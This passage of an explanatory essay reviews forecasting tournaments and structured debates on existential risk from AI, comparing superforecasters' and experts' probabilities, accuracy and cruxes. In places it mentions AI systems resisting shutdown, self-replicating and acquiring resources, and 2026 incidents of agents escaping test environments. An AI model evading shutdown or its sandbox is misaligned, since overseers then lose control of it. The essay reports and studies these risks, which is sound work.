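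The superforecasters also gave catastrophe a higher probability than the historical record alone would suggest. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that nothing in recorded history may meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed perhaps a fifth of humanity, but over decades. If 5,000 years have passed without such a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 1.5% chance of one in the next 78 years, a sixth of the superforecasters' median.

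None of these figures is very precise. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger warns that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. The format of the question also affects people's answers, as the institute's survey of the public showed.

### Reasons behind the AI forecasts

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. Both camps used broad and detailed evidence, and both cited past frequencies as well as theories.

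| | For a lower risk from AI | For a higher risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies and trends | Earlier predictions of human-level AI failed, and events that kill a tenth of humanity are extremely rare | Computing power has grown for decades, and recent AI progress was faster than experts predicted |
| Theories about causes | People will defend themselves and regulate AI, and a machine has little reason to kill people who pose no threat | A machine might prevent people from shutting it down, use up resources that they need, or improve itself rapidly |
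| Specific facts | About two million people live in the Sahara, and deep learning may have limits that more computing power can't overcome | GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it |

The sceptics' most detailed arguments were often about people and places. They argued that to bring the population below 5,000, a machine would have to reach small islands, deserts and forest villages. One team said a powerful machine would have no more reason to exterminate the people there than to exterminate raccoons. This is a good argument against extinction by 2100, but it hardly bears on catastrophe, because a machine could kill 10% of humanity without reaching remote places. The argument also assumes that the machine would hunt people deliberately. Another team suggested that a machine might lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting, which would kill people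 wherever they lived.

Forecasters drew different conclusions from the same facts about AI systems. One cited PaLM, Minerva, AlphaCode and Imagen, four recent systems for language, mathematics, programming and images, and argued that ten years earlier most researchers would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022. Others accepted that these systems were improving quickly but did not see success at particular tasks as progress towards general intelligence. To choose between these views, a forecaster needs a theory of what general intelligence requires, and more benchmark scores may not settle which theory is right.

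Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI and whose account Alexander quotes, found that many others suspected the recent progress was hype. They pointed out that earlier technologies, such as the internet, had raised economic growth by less than people predicted. This is an outside view that uses past claims about new technologies as the reference class. It gives a reason to discount large claims, but how much to discount them depends on how often such claims were right, which the account doesn't include. Past predictions also supported the other side, since some teams noted that forecasters had recently underestimated progress in AI.

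Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. Under this assumption, superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 6%. Without it, the same people's medians for extinction from AI had been 0.225% and 2%.

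Hadshar reads this as a more than fourfold increase in superforecasters' estimate of AI risk. But the later question was about human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause. The new figures of 1% and 6% are the same as the two groups' earlier medians for extinction from any cause. Participants may well have had AI in mind, since the question was about AGI, but some of the apparent increase could come from including other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Even when both groups assumed AGI, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'.

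Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. A broad belief about how fragile civilisation is, or how well governments respond to danger, could explain this pattern because it would affect all three estimates. So could a tendency to choose large or small numbers for anything unlikely. Technical knowledge of AI can't easily explain it, since that knowledge is of little use in estimating the risk from viruses. Facts about AI systems therefore probably explain less of the disagreement than a reader of the participants' written arguments would expect.

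### Why so few people changed their minds

By the end of the tournament, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants were methodical Bayesians. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, having little reason to fear that the outcome of a distant forecast would embarrass them. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not particularly extreme short-range ones.

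This evidence fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincerely held theory that predicts little harm now and a great deal later. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Someone who thinks AI will never be very powerful would also give ordinary short-range forecasts.

Even perfect Bayesians can disagree after sharing evidence, because a gap in their prior odds remains after they update. But a Bayesian should also treat the considered opinion of 80 or 89 other people as evidence, and the participants showed little sign of doing so.

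The format may have made persuasion harder. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how a machine would understand cause and effect, but who accepted that the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl's mathematical methods for reasoning about causes. Other participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, complained of slow replies and hastily written notes. One reader there said that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out.

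When the Forecasting Research Institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of them still didn't want to change their forecasts. More time on fewer questions might have helped. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later debate that tested this.

### The 38 questions that came due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the accuracy of the groups. The outcomes of 38 questions were known by mid-2025. The institute counts 172 questions in all, apparently by treating different dates and parts of a question as separate.

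Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by a statistically insignificant 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

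Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is a success for structural evidence, though partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

A no-change rule gets a perfect score on unlikely events until one of them occurs. Suppose a tournament has 20 independent questions about events with a 2% chance each. About two times in three, none of them will happen, and the rule will beat every forecaster who gave the correct 2%. Its success in 2025 is therefore no reason to put the risk of a catastrophe at zero.

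Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference between the groups. For example, if three people estimate a quantity as 40, 90 and 170, and the true value is 100, their average error is 47, but the error of their median is 10. There is weak evidence that the combined forecasts were slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, and they did not beat the trend rule.

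Taking the median can cancel errors that point in different directions, but not an error that nearly everyone shares. For example, both groups expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred by 2024, and the experts' forecasts were further off.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
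| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Both groups made the opposite mistake on AI, where language models did better than either group had expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to these outcomes.

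| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | – |

If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' forecasts. But all four probably had the same cause, since language models improved quickly at many tasks at once. If they count as a single surprise of average size, the ratio is only about 3. The true ratio is somewhere between these figures, probably much nearer 3.

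In the original report, the groups' forecasts for 2030 on the same three benchmarks differed little or not at all. The experts and superforecasters may therefore have expected similar progress by the end of the decade, while the experts gave more weight to very rapid progress before then. That would have helped the experts when progress was very rapid.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The results therefore don't support a general rule that generalists should distrust specialists who predict rapid change.

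### Short-range accuracy and long-range worry

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about each long-range risk, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use the near-term scores to judge whose long-term forecasts to believe. If the most accurate participants had all been worried, or all unworried, that would have been some evidence about the risk itself.

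This means neither side can claim that the people who were right about 2024 were, on the whole, closer to its view of 2100. Some views about 2100 may still be better than others, and forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods.

A real connection could have gone unnoticed, because luck has a large influence on scores from 38 questions. In general,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability,

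where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that comes from skill. Suppose the reliability is 0.25 and better forecasters really do tend to give lower risks, with a correlation of −0.25. The observed correlation would then be about −0.13. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a study of this size would probably miss it. The reliability here is invented, and the calculation ignores noise in the long-range forecasts, which would weaken the observed correlation further.

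An overall score close to average may also conceal good judgment about AI and poor judgment about other subjects. People who expect AI to transform the world should have done better on the AI benchmarks, but they would have lost points elsewhere if they also expected rapid progress in carbon capture or gave higher chances to events that never happened.

The participants were also fairly similar in forecasting skill. Small differences in skill among good forecasters may predict little about their long-range views, even if large differences would predict more. Similarly, height predicts basketball success much less well among professional players than in the whole population.

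Questions that resolve in 2030 will help show whether the superforecasters or the experts were more accurate. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only about 1.09. The forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 0.01% from superforecasters and 0.35% from experts, will be even less useful unless one happens.

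### Whom to trust on the distant risks

The superforecasters have the better documented record. They also have more practice with probabilities than most experts. But that record consists mostly of short-range forecasts, and little of it concerns new technology. In the 2025 check, where the questions were longer-range and more often technical, their advantage over the experts disappeared.

People who choose to study extinction may be more inclined than others to expect it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Social ties make the experts' opinions less independent, so 30 similar answers from them are weaker evidence than 30 from strangers. These ties don't show that the answers are wrong, because people who found good evidence of a danger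 would also join groups that worry about it. The superforecasters were also a small community, so their opinions may not have been fully independent either.

Domain knowledge should matter most where the past is a poor guide. Alexander noted that the superforecasters and experts mostly agreed when there was plenty of data, for example about global temperatures or how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. For a question about natural pandemics with a lower threshold than catastrophe, he calculated a base rate of about 20% by 2100. The superforecasters gave 4% and the experts 8%, and he thought both reasonable because medicine has improved since most of the plagues in the record. The groups disagreed most about engineered pathogens, nuclear war and AI, where generalists have less data for finding and adjusting a base rate.

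That argument would be stronger if the experts had known more about AI systems. McCluskey met no one in his part of the tournament who seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with. He saw only a fraction of the participants, but if the others were similar, the experts' higher estimates may come more from familiarity with arguments about risk than from technical evidence. Comparing the two groups would then reveal little about the value of such evidence.

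Alexander also deferred only partly to the tournament's results, lowering his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He would have lowered it further if he had found the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, more convincing. Examining the arguments behind a forecast is reasonable, but people usually find the other side's arguments weak, so this test lets almost everyone keep their original view, as the tournament's participants largely did.

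A person who trusted both groups equally would average their medians and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 7%. The figure would rise to 9.5% if that person treated the AI benchmark results as 3-to-1 evidence in the experts' favour and assumed they were equally strong evidence about which group is right about catastrophe. The last assumption is generous to the experts, since a group can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

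The two groups differed less in their priorities than in their probabilities. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. A third question asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. AI came first there too, except in the superforecasters' answers after the tournament, which put nuclear weapons ahead of AI. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI risk should get less money in total than nuclear risk, but that its funding in 2022 was further below the right level.

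## Structured debates between people who disagree about AI risk

Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, where the discussion covered 59 questions. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people in a smaller project to spend eight weeks on one disagreement, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. A journal version by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*.

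The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

### Who took part and what changed

The organisers chose eleven "sceptics" from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven participants were "concerned", and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and several had good public forecasting records. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the medians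 don't show what experts or superforecasters generally believe.

An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years and starting before 2100. Collapse meant a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or a population below one million. This definition is much narrower than the death of 10% of humanity. It also excludes a future in which machines take control but most people survive in reasonable comfort, which Carlsmith's definition would probably include.

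The sceptics read arguments for taking AI risk seriously and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
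|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast went from 250 times the sceptical group's to 167 times, and the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. Debate explains only part of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention. Another participant had learned more about the base rate of extinction among other species after humans appeared.

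The groups also forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the sceptical one 1%. So the argument that a few people would survive on remote islands explains only a small part of the disagreement. Of the 167-fold gap in the final forecasts, a factor of 32 is already present in the forecasts of mass death. The remaining factor of about 5 reflects whether such a disaster would be permanent. (This is rough, since it combines medians from different questions.)

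### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. People might have failed to understand one another, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters that go well beyond AI.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants could explain that extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, and sceptics could explain why it might be hard to give a machine safe goals. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's list of its own arguments began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which the sceptics' version of that list left out. The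 omission matters because this claim directly answers the sceptics' argument that many things would have to go wrong, although the survey quotes only one participant making it.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems more accurate, since some participants complained that the other side had misread them. Also, being able to list an argument doesn't show that someone appreciates its strength.

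### How much an answer is worth

To test whether the groups expected different things by 2030, the participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Each participant spent about ten minutes on most of the questions and about an hour on each of four others. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be after a "yes". The organisers used these two estimates and the original forecast to calculate how likely a catastrophe would be after a "no".

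From these forecasts they calculated each question's value of information. In an example from the study, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. The average of the two is her present forecast:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

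The expected size of the change is

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points.

The study used a logarithmic version of this measure, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It equals the improvement Alice expects in her log score. She expects an average score of −0.500 if she keeps her forecast at 20%, and −0.490 if she learns the answer to the question before forecasting. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would raise her score to 0. The question therefore provides about 2% of the improvement that certainty would, which made it one of the better questions for the concerned group.

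People who give a very low probability can't consistently expect to change it much. A sceptic at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise the forecast to 1%, because otherwise the forecast should already be above 0.1%. The table shows the median answers to six questions about the period to 2030. For comparison, the groups' medians at the start were 0.1% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
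|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
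| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

(Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.)

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves (superforecasters for the sceptics, alignment researchers for the concerned group) would change their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the median sceptic's forecast would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that either group would merely be deferring to its peers. People probably assume that if someone whose reasoning they trust has changed position by 2030, there must be new evidence that would persuade them too.

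Some popular topics had no value of information for the median person in either group. These included whether American economic growth will average at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government will require companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

The conditional forecasts may not be reliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AIs killing growing numbers of people, their median estimate of the risk after a "yes" was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar version, the median was 17%, and answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered theirs during the project because of policy.

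### The question expected to narrow the gap most

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation while operating "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 would expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030.

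Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, Blake's forecast will hardly change and Yael's will rise to 30.5%, so the gap will grow to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael's forecast will fall to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's views gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is

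0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

about one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%. Most of it would come from years passing without the dangerous abilities, which would reassure Yael.

The median sceptic would react to a positive finding much more than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, compared with about 1.5 for Yael, who already half expects the finding. Sceptics who dismissed theoretical arguments for AI risk were therefore willing to give detailed evidence considerable weight. But someone starting at 0.1% needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 330 to reach 25%. Two independent findings this strong would bring the median sceptic to only about 9%, and real findings about AI would seldom be independent. The study didn't cover combinations of events.

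Not everyone would become more worried after a positive finding. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, and that the news would probably lead people to work harder on safety. Some concerned participants said they would be less worried, because the finding would show that evaluators can detect such abilities in time.

Evaluations of whether models can copy themselves, obtain money or computing power, and resist deactivation bear directly on this question. So do incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got past the limits of test or training environments and reached outside computer systems. These incidents don't settle the question, because breaking into a system is different from surviving there and escaping shutdown, and an evaluator must conclude that models can do all three. The question appears to be still formally open in October 2026, more than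 four years before its deadline. People may also disagree about the detailed criteria. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one criterion, apparently for this question, was much harder to meet than the rest because leading models need specialised hardware.

### Finding more informative questions

In a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) examined whether interviews could produce better cruxes than the questions people already forecast. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for the chance that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. They then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change this forecast, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. Linked together, these events form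 a "conditional tree".

The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their estimate of the chance of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two kinds were equally informative. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

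The highest-rated question was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. Knowing the answer was worth 6.3% as much as knowing whether extinction would happen, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another high-rated question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. About a fifth of the interview questions concerned concrete harms, compared with 7% on the platforms, where almost half concerned faster AI progress.

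This is encouraging for the method, but there were only eight raters, and they had to judge many unlikely and distant events quickly. The comparison also favours the interviews, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, whether or not the answers would help much in forecasting extinction. And value of information measures how much people expect to change their forecasts rather than how much more accurate they would become, so someone with a mistaken theory of AI risk could find a useless question very informative.

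The eight raters were also more sceptical about existential risk than the experts, who were highly concerned. Both groups valued questions about concrete harm, but the experts gave more weight to alignment. The groups differed in forecasting skill and profession as well as in concern, so the study can't show why they preferred different evidence.

### More agreement over a thousand years

The questions about 2030 left most of the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration unexplained, but the two groups agreed more about the longer term. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thought by 2100. The groups also gave similar overall chances to a range of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average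 life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of the bad outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

(These are separate medians, so a column need not add up to 100%.)

The sceptics spread the risk more evenly over the period than the other group did, as Rosenberg and colleagues say. But the sceptics also regarded the years before 2200 as unusually dangerous, since their figures imply an average risk of about 0.1% a year until then and only about 0.02% a year afterwards.

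Timing doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the groups also differed on how bad the outcome would be. Sceptics put the chance that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.02%, while the concerned group put it at 12%. But sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did (4% compared with 2%) that people's misuse of AI would greatly reduce human well-being by then.

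The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people and that AI's physical abilities would take longer to develop than its mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision.

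Agreement about the economic effects of AI would not resolve the disagreement about risk either. The groups' median probabilities that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070 were 2% and 43%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four saw no effect. Fast growth might mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it.

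### Slow change and more capable species

The fourth explanation fits the evidence best. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technologies take longer to build and spread than their supporters expect, and people respond to danger along the way. To sceptics, extinction within 77 years therefore looked extraordinary. Concerned participants began from the idea that more capable species displace less capable ones, as when the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They thought it would be extraordinary for humanity to remain safe beside much more capable machines.

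Both starting points are structural arguments, one based on a historical pattern and the other on a causal law. The debate was therefore not between sceptics with broad evidence and worried experts with detailed evidence, even though the concerned group knew more about AI.

The groups differed in how far they trusted theories with several steps. Sceptics thought reality usually turns out to be more complicated than such theories, and some compared the fear of AI with the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Concerned participants were more willing to follow an argument from a machine's goals to its need for resources, and from there to conflict with humans. They thought base rates are of little use in predicting an event that would change the world radically.

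This helps explain why eight weeks of discussion had so little effect. A sceptic who already expects theoretical arguments for AI risk to be persuasive and wrong learns almost nothing from hearing another one. A concerned participant may accept that technology has never caused extinction and still think that this fact comes from the wrong reference class. Both can fully understand the other's argument and still give it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

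Rosenberg and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, but suggest possibilities including training, personality and social incentives. They noticed that sceptics met deadlines more often and spent more time on each question, which may mean that sceptics were more conscientious. This is only weak evidence, because there were 22 participants and the organisers recruited them in different ways.

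### Whether the worried side has to argue from theory

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary proposed a simpler reason for the concerned group's reliance on theory. Nobody has built an AI with broadly human-level abilities or a technology that could kill everyone, and supply chains have never been able to run without people. Someone who expects this record to continue can point to it, while someone who expects a break has to explain why the future will be different. On this view, the concerned group argued from theory because its position required it, rather than from any preference for theory.

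The debate itself offers some support for this. On the narrower question of AI progress, the recent trend favoured the concerned group, whose members extrapolated the growth in computing power and model performance. The sceptics had to explain why the trend would break. They argued that AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs and might run out of useful training data, and some distrusted extrapolation from trends. So both sides relied on the historical pattern when it supported their view and on theory when it didn't. A better test would give the same people questions unrelated to AI, including some where the concerned group expects continuity. Another commenter wrote that people who trusted long arguments only about AI might be making a special exception for an idea they were attached to.

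Explaining why people argue from theory doesn't make their theory more likely to be true. One commenter accepted the burden-of-proof explanation but pointed out that forecasters get no extra credit for defending a difficult position. The commenter added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. The objection is serious, and the commenter is probably right that such arguments often fail, but nobody in the exchange counted how often they do.

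Even a high failure rate among long arguments would not easily justify the sceptics' median of 0.12%. If the concerned group's reasoning implies a 25% risk when it is sound, a sceptic who gives it a one in 20 chance of being sound should estimate the risk to be at least 1.25%. To stay at 0.12%, the sceptic can give it at most about a one in 200 chance. The commenter said that the exercise would have looked quite different if the superforecasters had ended at 1% or 2%. Sceptics can defend a lower figure on other grounds, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

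The historical record is also not enough on its own to support the sceptics' case. If machines become dangerous only after they surpass people, centuries of survival without such machines are about equally likely whether or not the danger is real. The record still helps in judging how soon such machines might arrive and how well people control dangerous technologies. But treating the lack of a precedent as proof of safety would be the mistake that Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

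## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, but many forecasts of how fast AI would improve have reached their deadlines. Four forecasting approaches now have short track records: assuming that nothing will change, extending the recent trend, building a broad model of what drives progress, and relying on experts' detailed knowledge.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

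Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a monthly AI newsletter, asked its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were an unusual group. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

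| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
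| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The starting values include OpenAI's o3 model, which came out around the time of the survey. Some respondents saw lower figures, such as 55% for SWE-bench Verified.)

The rule of assuming no change, which did so well in the 2022 tournament, was a poor guide to AI benchmarks. It would have been less accurate than the median forecast on every measure except public concern. On SWE-bench Verified, it would have missed by 9 percentage points, close to the median forecast's error of 7. On OSWorld, it would have missed by 48 points, while the median forecast missed by about 13.

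The written explanations suggest why the forecasts were too low. On Cybench, some respondents argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, which might look like evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Both arguments relied on details of the particular case, and they made the forecasts worse. On revenue, many respondents did extend a trend, assuming that revenue would double or triple each year. But the starting figure they saw was out of date, and revenue then grew faster than before. Even tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

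Respondents also gave the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone by. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could resolve.)

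Respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. The 80% ranges that some of them gave contained the outcome 77% of the time, averaged over the seven measures in the table. The lowest rate was 58%, for revenue. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think they mean little for the wider world.

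### Experts whose dates kept moving

Two older surveys show how hard it is to tell whether forecasters were knowledgeable or lucky. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. By the time of Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, six milestones had come later than the median forecast and six earlier, about what good forecasters would get. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers, and nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none later. ChatGPT reached five of those nine about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

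Respondents' knowledge of the field had not declined in the six years between the surveys. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something of medium difficulty, whatever year it is. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the surveys, halfway between staying the same and moving the full six years. Forecasts made this way can look accurate in one survey and very inaccurate in the next, so the success of 2016 is weaker evidence of expertise than it first seems.

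Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's practised forecasters beat Laplace's rule, which estimates probabilities from a count of past events, but their gain was smaller on the AI questions (0.88) than on all questions (1.25). AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

### A date calculated from computing power

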